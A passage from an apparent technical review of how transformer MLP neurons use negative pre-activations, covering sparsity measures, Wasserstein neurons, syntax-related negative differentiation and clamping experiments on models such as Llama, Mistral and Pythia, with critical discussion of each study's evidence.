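For inputs around −0.75, the output is a fairly steady offset, and for inputs around −4 it is practically zero. Around −2, the interference changes the output by a factor of six. Universal neurons could be in any of these ranges. Gurnee and colleagues mainly report their statistics as percentiles within a layer, which show that universal neurons have lower inputs than other neurons in the same layer, but not whether those inputs are usually near −1 or near −4.

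Some neurons have inputs above zero most of the time. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons with very high firing rates had read and write vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, so when active they partly remove what they detect. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network, and they tended not to be universal. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they don't fully understand.

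Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, later repeated the search in five GPT-2 small models at three points during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%, close to the original 4.16%, even though they used far less text and a slightly different criterion. However, the share depends heavily on the cut-off. At the last of the three points, a cut-off of 0.4 gave 11.33% and one of 0.6 gave 2.41%.

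Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, and the model's predictions changed substantially. They report that doing the same to all other neurons had little effect. That would be remarkable, since the other neurons make up about 94% of the total. The result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The replication measures how many neurons recur and how much they matter, but it doesn't test the earlier findings about bias, skew and firing rate.

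### Exact zeros and dead neurons in ReLU models

In an ungated ReLU model, researchers can find the share of pre-activations that are zero or negative by counting zero activations. This share is the model's activation sparsity.

*BitSparse* (2026) reports sparsity in two models with squared ReLU. In a transformer with 162 million parameters, sparsity began at about 50%, as expected from a symmetric distribution, and quickly rose to 82% during training. In the trained 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model, it averaged 92.7% and was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. Squared ReLU has no negative tail, yet training also made most of these models' pre-activations negative. The leftward shift in Oskin's GELU model is therefore not evidence that the model learned to use the tail.

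Some ReLU neurons never seem to fire. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the models and called a neuron dead if it was never active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. Dead neurons were common in the first half of the network and absent from the second half. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often.

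Voita and colleagues' explanation is that early layers deal mostly with simple patterns, such as individual words. There are relatively few of these, so a large model can give many of them their own neuron. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that respond to only one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word. For over 80% of these neurons, the write vector points away from the tokens that trigger them. So a ReLU neuron can suppress something without a negative activation, by using a positive activation and a write vector that points the other way.

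Voita and colleagues acknowledge that a dead neuron may respond only to something very rare. If a neuron fires on average once every 10 million tokens, and its firings are independent, it has about a 14% chance of never firing in 20 million tokens. It would still fire about 100 times in a billion tokens of training text, so it could keep learning, unlike the permanently inactive neuron in the "dying ReLU" argument. The pattern across layers also suggests that unlucky weight updates aren't the whole explanation, since it's unclear why they would spare the second half of the network.

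Counts of dead neurons also vary between otherwise similar models. In three ReLU models that Oskin trained with different random seeds, 0.9%, 4.7% and 10.2% of neurons responded to nothing. In his sigmoid models, the share ranged from 0.2% to 4.1%. The ranges overlap, so he doesn't treat the difference between ReLU and sigmoid as a finding.

### When a smooth neuron counts as inactive

GELU and SiLU return exactly zero only at an input of zero, apart from rounding, so counting zeros in a smooth model finds almost nothing. A researcher must decide how small an output has to be before the neuron counts as inactive. Take eight invented GELU neurons with these pre-activations:

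| Pre-activation | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | −0.0001 | −0.046 | −0.159 | −0.154 | −0.046 | 0.054 | 0.346 | 1.954 |

If only exact zeros count as inactive, all eight neurons are active, whereas five are inactive if all negative values count. With a threshold on absolute value, one neuron is inactive at 0.01, three at 0.05 and six at 0.2. For ungated GELU neurons, any threshold above about 0.17, the depth of the dip, makes every neuron with a negative input inactive.

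*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why methods designed for ReLU don't carry over to functions such as SiLU. Some earlier researchers used a one-sided rule that treats every activation below a small positive number as inactive. This rule discards many of SiLU's non-negligible negative outputs. Applying the threshold to absolute values solves that problem, but it is hard to choose one threshold that suits all layers.

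They prefer a rule that looks at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. It skips neurons whose contribution is shorter than some length ε, and chooses ε separately for each layer so that every layer has the same relative error:

relative error = length of the sum of skipped contributions / length of the MLP's full output

This allows for cancellation, since many small contributions may add up to very little if their directions are unrelated, but produce a large error if they point the same way. Luo and colleagues then raise the permitted error until the model's perplexity has increased by 1%, and define the model's sparsity as the share of neurons skipped at that point.

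Even for ReLU, the number of active neurons depends on how "active" is defined. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, 61% fewer neurons counted as active under this rule than under a count of nonzero activations, so most of the neurons with nonzero activations contributed little.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, define sparsity by performance on tasks. Their rule keeps the largest values in a vector until these make up a chosen fraction of the sum of the absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. They define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance.

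A model's critical sparsity can vary with the benchmark. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, it ranged from about 51% on one benchmark to 83% on another. Luo and colleagues likewise warn that their measure depends on the text used for the test.

### How training data changes sparsity

Luo and colleagues trained models with between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, using gated MLPs with either ReLU or SiLU in the gate. They tracked the activation ratio, the share of neurons that their rule doesn't skip. With more training data, the ratio fell in ReLU models and rose in SiLU models. They fitted a curve to each:

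- ReLU: *A*(*D*) = exp(−*cD*^α + *b*) + *A*₀
- SiLU: *A*(*D*) = −*c* / *D*^α + *A*₀

Here *D* is the number of training tokens in billions, *A*₀ is the limit that the ratio approaches with unlimited data, and *b*, *c* and α are constants fitted to each model. The fitted curve for the smallest ReLU model gives an activation ratio of about 7.9% after 10 billion tokens and 6.7% after 100 billion. The curve for the smallest SiLU model gives 37.5% and 39.8%.

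The two trends run in opposite directions, but both are small compared with the difference between the activation functions. Across the five model sizes, the limit was between 6% and 8% for ReLU and between 38% and 41% for SiLU. Luo and colleagues used the same definition of "inactive" for both, so the gap shows that SiLU models spread their output over more neurons. Some of the extra active neurons could have negative gate values, since SiLU gives these a nonzero output, but the ratio doesn't separate neurons by sign. Luo and colleagues didn't train models with GELU, so it's unclear which trend a GELU model would follow.

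Studies disagree about whether larger models are sparser. Voita and colleagues found more dead neurons in larger OPT models, and Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity tends to rise with size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Luo and colleagues found that size had little effect on the limit of sparsity. The models they compared had at most 1.2 billion parameters and nearly the same ratio of width to number of layers. The other studies used released models that were often much larger and varied in their proportions. Any of these differences, or the different definitions of sparsity, could explain the disagreement.

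Small activations don't always come from the activation function. Szatkowski and colleagues compared the gate, after its activation function, with the MLP's input vector, which hasn't passed through one. At most of the model sizes they tested, the gate tolerated no more sparsity than the input vector. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) similarly reports that the inputs to every weight matrix in SiLU models are concentrated around zero. A high sparsity figure in a modern model is therefore weak evidence about how its neurons respond to negative inputs.

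### Occupying the negative region without using it

Two hypothetical models can have the same share of negative inputs but very different negative outputs. In one model, 63% of the neurons have a pre-activation of −1 on every token, and the rest always have positive pre-activations. The negative neurons each output a constant −0.159, so a single constant vector could replace them all without changing the model's behaviour. In the other model, every neuron has a negative pre-activation on 63% of tokens, and its value on those tokens varies between −2 and 0 depending on the context. The negative outputs therefore vary with the text, so later layers could use them.

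A part of the tail where inputs rarely fall could also matter, if a neuron subtracts its write vector only when a certain feature appears. If the feature appears on one token in a thousand, these negative activations would barely show up in a histogram. A researcher who counted only positive activations as firing, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would classify this neuron as dead.

Negative outputs that vary may still have no effect on the model's predictions, because other neurons' outputs can cancel them or later layers can be insensitive to them. Unlike a histogram, the sparsity measures of Luo et al. and Szatkowski et al. test for an effect by removing values and checking how well the model still performs. But both select values by absolute size, removing small positive and small negative ones together, so they can't separate the contribution of negative activations from that of weakly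 positive ones.

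## Neurons that separate inputs within the negative region

A neuron can distinguish two tokens even if its pre-activation is negative for both, by giving one a value just below zero and the other a value far below. Kong, Ning and colleagues call this negative differentiation in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025). They report that a small group of neurons does it often, mainly with grammatical words such as "the" and "for".

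They chose these neurons with two measures from a study of model compression, *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (2025). In that study, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues noticed that most neurons' pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve, while a few neurons have very irregular distributions. They named the irregular ones Wasserstein neurons, after the measure they used to find them.

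### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance (WD) between two distributions is the least average distance that one would have to move the values of the first to turn it into the second. For a single neuron, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run text through the model and record the neuron's pre-activations.
2. Subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Sort the results, and match each one with the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
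4. Average the absolute differences between the matched values.

As a formula,

WD = ∫₀¹ |*F*⁻¹(*z*) − Φ⁻¹(*z*)| d*z*

Here *F*⁻¹(*z*) is the value below which a fraction *z* of the neuron's rescaled pre-activations fall, and Φ⁻¹(*z*) is the corresponding value for the standard normal distribution.

A neuron with normally distributed pre-activations has a WD of 0. One whose pre-activations took only two values, equally often, would have a WD of about 0.535. In Llama-2-7B, Sawmya and colleagues show a randomly chosen neuron with a WD of 0.050 and a Wasserstein neuron with a WD of 0.524. Wasserstein neurons have no fixed WD cut-off. Researchers take the 1%, 3% or 5% of neurons in a layer with the highest WD, depending on the experiment, so Wasserstein neurons are the extreme end of a range and not a separate type.

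WD doesn't depend on where zero is, because step 2 removes the mean. Reversing the sign of every pre-activation wouldn't change WD either. So a high WD shows that a neuron's distribution has an unusual shape, but not whether the unusual part lies above or below zero.

Models depend heavily on these neurons. When Sawmya and colleagues zeroed many of the weights in the 3% of neurons with the highest WD in Llama-3-8B, performance fell much further than when they did the same to random neurons, and further than when they chose the neurons with the largest weights. But removing weights changes both positive and negative pre-activations, so this experiment couldn't show which side of zero was important.

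### Mapping difficulty

The second measure, mapping difficulty (MD), is higher when a neuron gives very different pre-activations to similar inputs. For a pair of inputs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ with pre-activations *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ, the neuron's score is

(|*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ| / *N*ᵧ) / (‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖ / *N*ₓ)

*N*ₓ is the largest distance between any two inputs, and *N*ᵧ is the median distance between two pre-activations. MD is the average score over many pairs. Sawmya and colleagues chose the median for *N*ᵧ because the widely separated pairs they wanted to detect would have inflated a mean, and a few outliers would have determined a maximum.

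Suppose the largest distance between inputs is 10 and the median distance between pre-activations is 0.5. Two inputs that are 2 apart have pre-activations of −0.7 and −3, so their score is (2.3 / 0.5) / (2 / 10) = 23. Two other inputs that are 8 apart, with pre-activations that differ by 0.4, score 1.

Before the activation function, a neuron computes the dot product of its read vector with the input, so *y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ equals the read vector's dot product with *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ. A neuron can therefore separate two similar inputs widely only if the difference between them points largely along its read vector.

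Sawmya and colleagues call neurons with high MD "entangled". These neurons separate closely related inputs, so "entangled" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "polysemantic".

### How well the two measures agree

Kong and colleagues mostly select neurons by WD and treat it as a stand-in for MD. To check this, they listed the top 1% of neurons by each measure in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They also made lists by skewness and kurtosis, ignoring sign. The last column below is calculated from the Jaccard index.

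| Measures compared | Jaccard index across layers | Share of one list that is also on the other |
|---|---|---|
| WD and MD | 0.67 to 0.83 | 80% to 91% |
| WD and skewness | 0.24 to 0.53 | 39% to 69% |
| WD and kurtosis | 0.08 to 0.28 | 15% to 44% |

WD and MD clearly pick out similar neurons, but some of the agreement probably follows from how they are defined. If all inputs were equally far apart, MD would be the mean gap between pre-activations divided by the median gap. This ratio depends only on the shape of the pre-activation distribution, as WD does. A high MD is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that a neuron specialises in separating similar inputs.

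Plots of individual neurons give more direct evidence. For a random neuron in Pythia-1.4B, Sawmya and colleagues found that the gap between pre-activations shrank as the inputs became more alike. For a Wasserstein neuron in the same layer, the pre-activations of some fairly similar inputs differed by almost the neuron's whole range.

### A ReLU model and a GELU model

Kong and colleagues compared example Wasserstein neurons from the second MLP of OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, and of Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, to see where the irregular part of the distribution lies. It was above zero in OPT but concentrated below zero in Pythia.

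This is expected because an ungated ReLU neuron gets no gradient below zero, so training can't directly arrange those values in a useful way. ReLU models can still have mostly negative pre-activations, as the sparsity measurements showed. Pythia differs here in the shape of the distribution below zero, not in the number of values there.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the activation function, because OPT and Pythia also differ in their training data and other parts of their design. A stronger test would be to train the same model twice, once with each function, and compare the Wasserstein neurons.

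### Neuron 5176

Kong and colleagues examine neuron 5176 in Pythia's second MLP in detail. They drew 2,000 random tokens from Wikipedia text, formed 1,000 pairs, and ranked the pairs by the score used in MD. The ten highest-scoring pairs mostly involved grammatical words. In one, the neuron separated the preposition "for" from the determiner "the".

In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much more negative than the other. A researcher who looked only at the neuron's positive activations would miss these differences.

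Ten pairs out of 1,000 show the neuron at its most extreme, and Kong and colleagues present it as an illustration. They also looked at other neurons in the same layer, and the most separated pairs had a recognisable theme in each:

- Neuron 1168 separates "and" from a variety of other tokens.
- Neuron 4093 mainly separates past-tense verbs.
- Neuron 4457 separates prepositions and similar words from determiners.
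- Neuron 4606 separates punctuation from other tokens.
- Neuron 5776 separates numbers from other tokens.
- Neuron 6984 separates determiners.

Common grammatical words would appear often in any random sample. Kong and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each neuron's 50 most separated pairs with the frequency of each part of speech in the text, and found certain categories heavily over-represented. The result may still be biased, because MD tends to be higher for pairs of similar inputs. If the model represents determiners and prepositions by similar vectors, such pairs could rank highly for many neurons, including ordinary ones. But this bias can't be the whole explanation, since it wouldn't produce a different theme for each neuron. Running the same analysis on neurons with low WD would show how much of the grammatical pattern is specific to Wasserstein neurons.

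### What remains after the activation function

WD and MD both describe pre-activations, but later layers receive only the activation function's output. The table below shows the outputs, calculated from the formulas, for four pairs of pre-activations.

| Pre-activations | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 and −3 | 0 and 0 | −0.169 and −0.004 | −0.232 and −0.142 |
| −0.4 and −1.18 | 0 and 0 | −0.138 and −0.140 | −0.161 and −0.277 |
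| −0.7 and −2.07 | 0 and 0 | −0.169 and −0.040 | −0.232 and −0.232 |
| −0.7 and 1.6 | 0 and 1.6 | −0.169 and 1.512 | −0.232 and 1.331 |

With the first pair, a GELU neuron subtracts about a sixth of its write vector for one token and almost nothing for the other. A SiLU neuron would subtract some of its write vector for both, and the difference would be a little over half as large. Kong and colleagues describe neuron 5176 in the same way as the GELU neuron. GELU brings its most negative values close to zero but not the less negative ones, so an appreciable difference remains.

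GELU maps the second pair to almost the same output, because the two values lie on either side of GELU's minimum. SiLU keeps them well apart, but it has the same problem with the third pair. So two tokens can give a neuron different negative pre-activations and still produce nearly equal outputs, depending on the pre-activations and the activation function.

WD and MD also don't measure the overall scale of the pre-activations, which determines how much of GELU's tail a neuron uses. High scores on both therefore don't guarantee that a neuron passes any negative signal to later layers.

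Even when a difference survives GELU, it is small. The first and last pairs in the table are equally far apart before GELU, but afterwards the pair that straddles zero is about ten times as far apart as the other pair. Any two negative pre-activations are at most about 0.170 apart after GELU. Such a small difference could affect the model's predictions only if the neuron had a long write vector, several neurons worked together, or later layers were sensitive to small changes.

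### How often both inputs are negative

To measure how common negative differentiation is, Kong and colleagues examined the 5% of neurons with the highest MD in each layer of Pythia 1.4B. For each neuron, they took the 100 most separated of 1,000 random input pairs and grouped them by the signs of their two pre-activations. Pairs with two negative pre-activations were most common in layer 2 and made up at least 30% of the total in every layer except the first. Pairs with two positive pre-activations were comparatively rare.

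The 30% figure needs a baseline. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activations follow a normal distribution, with no special structure, and take the tenth of random pairs with the largest gaps. Their signs then depend only on where the centre of the distribution lies:

| Centre of the distribution | Both negative | One of each | Both positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 1.09 standard deviations below zero | 31% | 69% | Almost none |

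The second row uses one of the distributions that fit Oskin's histogram of a GPT-2-sized model. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it ignores the distances between inputs and Wasserstein neurons are by definition not normally distributed. But a normal distribution shifted to the left would produce about as many negative pairs as Kong and colleagues found in many layers. So although the shares show that a large part of the separation happens below zero, they don't show that these neurons are specially organised to separate inputs there.

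The baseline also helps interpret the results from training. Kong and colleagues tracked the most entangled neurons of layer 2 across Pythia's saved checkpoints. At the start, nearly all of the most separated pairs had one positive and one negative pre-activation, as expected for an untrained network (first row of the table). Negative pairs then quickly became common as the share of mixed pairs fell, while positive pairs remained uncommon. Training could have caused this by building structure below zero, shifting the whole distribution to the left, or both.

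The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated neurons and uses SiLU. Kong and colleagues found that mixed pairs of gate values dominated at every depth. Negative pairs were less common than in Pythia, though more frequent in early layers than in later ones. Part of the difference between the models may come from the selection, since for Llama they used only the top 0.5% of neurons and the 50 most separated pairs. A wider gap between two values is more likely to include zero, so a stricter selection favours mixed pairs.

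They also found that clamping Wasserstein neurons in Llama tended to reduce grammatical accuracy more in layers with more negative pairs. They consider this suggestive at most, because clamping erases all of the difference within a negative pair but only part of it within a mixed pair.

### When these neurons appear

Sawmya and colleagues measured WD at 17 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. All neurons began with roughly normal distributions, as expected from random weights. The neurons that would end up with the highest WD had separated from the rest by 5,000 training steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and their WD then levelled off. That was the first checkpoint they examined after the start, so the separation may have happened sooner.

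Kong and colleagues extended this to Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They followed the neurons that were in the top 1% by WD at the end of training, and in most of the models these emerged within about 25,000 steps, or 50 billion tokens. Some rise was inevitable because they chose the neurons by their final WD, but how early it came is informative. The maximum WD was generally higher in larger models. *Input differentiation via negative computation*, a preliminary workshop paper by Kong, Ning and Shavit, reports that Wasserstein neurons are also more prevalent and learn faster in larger models.

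The two studies measured changes in these neurons' weights differently, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to disagree. Sawmya and colleagues measured the total distance from the starting values and found that these neurons' weights moved no further than other neurons' weights did. Kong and colleagues measured the change of direction over each stretch of 10,000 steps and found that it was larger than average early in training and much smaller than average later. A neuron that changes quickly and then settles can end up as far from its starting point as one that changes slowly throughout.

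Wasserstein neurons appear early in training, during the same period in which models learn grammar. Kong and colleagues tested each checkpoint on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), which contains about 350,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "The authors laugh" and "The authors laughs". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Across checkpoints, average accuracy correlated strongly with the WD of the neurons the researchers were following.

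This correlation is weak evidence that the neurons help with grammar. Many things about a language model change rapidly at first and then stabilise, including some basic properties of its gradients, as Sawmya and colleagues mention. Any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate across checkpoints, even if neither affects the other. Showing a causal link requires changing the neurons themselves, and TSE accuracy fell when Kong and colleagues clamped them.

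## Removing or reversing negative values in trained models

Kong and colleagues tested whether trained models depend on negative pre-activations by clamping them, which means replacing a pre-activation *g* with max(*g*, 0). A clamped neuron works as before when its pre-activation is positive and outputs zero when it is negative. The weights stay the same, and the model gets no further training.

### Clamping one neuron in a hundred

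Kong and colleagues clamped the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance (WD) in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, which all have SiLU gates. They first measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Clamping 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen. Clamping the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

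Clamping the Wasserstein neurons, 1% of all neurons, raised perplexity, and a model that predicts text less well may make more grammatical mistakes simply because it is worse overall. The researchers therefore added a second control that raised perplexity by the same amount. They clamped the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance (WD), which took about 40% of each layer in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. Llama has 14,336 neurons per layer, so the control clamped about 5,700 per layer, compared with 143 in the main experiment.

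They tested grammar with TSE and with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs and covers a wider range of constructions. A model that guesses scores 50% on both. They also ran eight benchmarks that don't target grammar, including science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent. The rows for other tasks are simple averages of the eight published scores.

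| Model | Test | Unmodified | 1% Wasserstein clamped | Perplexity-matched control | 1% random clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Other tasks | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral | Other tasks | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
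| Qwen | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen | Other tasks | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

Llama's TSE accuracy falls from 34 points above chance to 5, and Mistral's falls similarly, although 99% of the neurons in both models are untouched. The perplexity-matched control slightly improves TSE accuracy in both models.

The BLiMP score falls far less than the TSE score, by 3.7 points in Llama and 5.4 in Mistral. TSE covers only three families of construction: subject–verb agreement, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. A collapse in one or two of these would sharply lower the TSE average. But BLiMP tests subject–verb agreement too, so the size of the difference is still puzzling.

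Kong and colleagues call the pattern a double dissociation, meaning that each of two interventions does more harm to a different ability. Mistral's results fit this pattern well. In Llama, the clamp costs 3.7 points on BLiMP and 3.9 points on the average of the other tasks, so BLiMP alone does not suggest that the clamp harms grammar more than other abilities. The evidence for a double dissociation in Llama comes from TSE and from the contrast with the perplexity-matched control, which lowers the other tasks by more than 10 points and leaves BLiMP unchanged.

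The dissociation is much weaker in Qwen. Clamping Wasserstein neurons still harms grammar more than the control does, but by only 0.7 points on BLiMP. It also does more harm than the control on four of the eight other benchmarks, including both sets of ARC science questions. If all language models relied on this mechanism for syntax, the dissociation should have been clearer in a third model of similar size.

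The researchers also compared the Wasserstein clamp with the matched control token by token in Llama. They subtracted the average difference in surprisal (the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the actual token) and grouped the remaining differences by part of speech. After this subtraction, determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles were harder to predict under the Wasserstein clamp, while nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were not. Subtracting the average forces some categories above zero and others below, so the result shows that the damage was greater for grammatical words, but nouns and other content words may also have become harder to predict.

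Kong and colleagues got the same qualitative results in Llama when they chose neurons by mapping difficulty instead of WD. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on the choice of measure, though the two sets of neurons mostly overlap.

Neither control matches the size of the output that the clamp removes. Wasserstein neurons may have larger negative gate outputs, larger linear values or longer write vectors than random neurons. If so, clamping them would do more damage regardless of the shape of their distributions. The perplexity-matched control equalises the total damage to prediction but spreads it over many times more neurons. A control group of ordinary neurons with equally large outputs below zero would show whether the irregular shape itself matters.

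### Where in the network the damage begins

Kong and colleagues located the damage by dividing Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and clamping the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons in one group at a time. The early groups were by far the most sensitive. On BLiMP, errors rose most for subject–verb agreement and for ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in ("Anna bought two books and Tom bought three"). On TSE, clamping only the first four layers increased errors on words such as "ever" by 20%.

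They then clamped the first group, the first two groups, and so on through the network. Errors grew steadily on both benchmarks. The paper describes small early errors as compounding across depth, but the steady growth alone doesn't show this, since clamping more neurons should do more damage anyway. Compounding would mean that clamping several groups together does more harm than the total from clamping each one separately.

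The sensitivity of the early layers fits the finding that negative differentiation is more common there, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. Every later layer depends on the output of the early layers, so a disturbance near the start has more layers to spread through. Kong and colleagues report layer-by-layer results only for Wasserstein neurons. The same experiment with random or low-WD neurons would show how fragile early layers are in general.

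### The evidence from a GELU model

All the scores in the table come from models with SiLU in a gate. Kong and colleagues ran one benchmark experiment with GELU, on Pythia 1.4B, whose neurons are ungated. They took the 5% of neurons with the highest WD, clamped them at a series of training checkpoints and measured the increase in errors on BLiMP and TSE. The clamp caused more errors at checkpoints where these neurons' average WD was higher. The random and perplexity-matched controls showed little or no such trend.

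The experiment shows that Pythia comes to depend on the negative pre-activations of these particular neurons. The damage from clamping them grew over training, while the damage from the controls stayed roughly level. Some growth was inevitable, because a model that has barely begun training scores close to 50% and a clamp can't lower its accuracy much, but this limit applies equally to the controls.

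This is also the most direct benchmark evidence about GELU's own tail. An ungated neuron has no linear value, so clamping removes only its negative activations. However, the evidence comes from a single, fairly small model and involves five times the share of neurons that was enough to ruin TSE accuracy in Llama.

### What a clamped gate removes

In a gated model, the clamp acts on the gate value, but what the neuron contributes also depends on its linear value.

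SiLU maps a gate value of −1.2 to about −0.28. If the linear value is 6, the activation is about −1.67, and the neuron subtracts its write vector. If the linear value is −6, the activation is about +1.67, and the neuron adds the vector. Clamping the gate sets both activations to zero. The Llama results therefore show that the model depends on what its neurons do when their gates are negative, but not that it depends on negative activations specifically.

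The clamp also discards any information in the linear value. An unclamped gate fixed at −1.2 would still pass on about a quarter of the linear value, with its sign reversed, so any variation in the linear value from token to token would reach the residual stream. Damage from clamping could then come from losing differences between negative gate values, from losing the linear value, or from both. The interventions in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which covers gated models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, act on the product of the gate and linear values. Intervening on the product would let researchers remove negative and positive activations separately while the gate is below zero.

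Gerstner and Schütze explain that such outputs might matter because a weakly negative gate reverses the neuron's usual effect. For example, a neuron that normally strengthens the direction for the token "review" weakens it when the gate is weakly negative.

*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports that this reversal happens on a large scale. The paper measures how far each MLP damps, or partly cancels, what the previous layer just wrote. In every gated model it examined, most or all of the damping came from neurons that had their gates closed and would have strengthened that contribution with them open. These neurons accounted for 71% to 140% of the total damping. The share could exceed 100% because some other neurons had the opposite effect.

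*Closed Gates Leak* found that in Pythia-160m, GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, which have no gates, the damping came from active neurons whose write vectors oppose their read vectors. Clamping Llama's gates may therefore disrupt a general process that ungated GELU models carry out with positive activations. If that accounts for part of the damage in Llama, the size of the damage is a poor guide to how much a GELU model depends on its negative tail.

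### Four altered versions of SiLU

Kong and colleagues also tried four changes to the SiLU curve. They applied each change to the neurons with the highest WD and, for comparison, to the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The outputs below follow from the definitions of these changes.

| Version | Output at −1 | Output at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SiLU | −0.269 | 1.762 |
| Negative side set to zero (clamping) | 0 | 1.762 |
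| Positive side replaced by ReLU | −0.269 | 2 |
| Positive side set to zero | −0.269 | 0 |
| Sign of the negative side reversed | 0.269 | 1.762 |

Replacing GELU's positive side with ReLU changed performance very little, so the slight curve above zero doesn't matter much. Setting the positive side to zero hurt performance considerably more than setting the negative side to zero. Kong and colleagues take this to mean that the positive side carries most of the information.

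*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* gives some idea of how much strongly positive gates contribute, though only in tiny models. In a SwiGLU model with 30 million parameters, only 5% of gate values were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the squared size of the activations. In a model with 9 million parameters, 2.7% of gate values accounted for 49%. Weakly positive and negative gates together accounted for the rest.

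Reversing the sign of negative values had the largest effect. Reversing it in the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2277, which makes a language model useless. This was worse than zeroing the positive side of the same share of neurons. Kong and colleagues conclude that the negative sign carries essential information. They point out that reversing it preserves the size of each negative response, and so should largely preserve the statistics that the model's normalisation relies on.

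But reversing the sign of a negative output also shifts it twice as far as clamping it to zero, for example from −0.269 to 0.269 instead of to 0. Clamping 2% of the neurons roughly doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. If the logarithm of perplexity rose in proportion to the size of the shift, reversing the sign would multiply perplexity by 4, giving about 26. If it rose with the square of the shift, the factor would be 16, giving about 104. Both are far below 2277, so a simple rule about distance doesn't explain the result.

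The remaining damage could come from false information rather than lost information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which changing a component can harm a model: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat one input as another or produce combinations of values that never occurred in training. Later layers then receive values outside the range they were trained on, and their errors can compound.

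Reversing the sign of the negative outputs removes little information, because it preserves their size, but it passes a lot of false information to later layers. On every token with a negative gate, the neuron adds its write vector where it should subtract it, or the reverse. This may ruin a model that would have worked tolerably with the outputs removed. The perplexity of 2277 is therefore good evidence that later layers respond to the sign of these outputs, but much weaker evidence of how much the model needs them.

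Clamping affects negative pairs more than mixed ones in Kong and colleagues' pair analysis, and reversing the sign has the same imbalance, although they hope it also helps with this problem. If two tokens give outputs of −0.1 and −0.25, clamping changes the difference between them from 0.15 to 0, and reversing the sign changes it to −0.15. For outputs of −0.1 and 1, clamping reduces the difference from 1.1 to 1, and reversing the sign reduces it to 0.9. In both cases, the reversal changes the difference by twice as much as the clamp.

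### Whether zero is a neutral value

Clamping sets negative outputs to zero, and its results are easiest to interpret if zero means "no information". For model components in general, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that zeroing a component can take a model well outside the activations it normally produces. Two common alternatives stay closer to them:

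- Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of texts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output from a different text.

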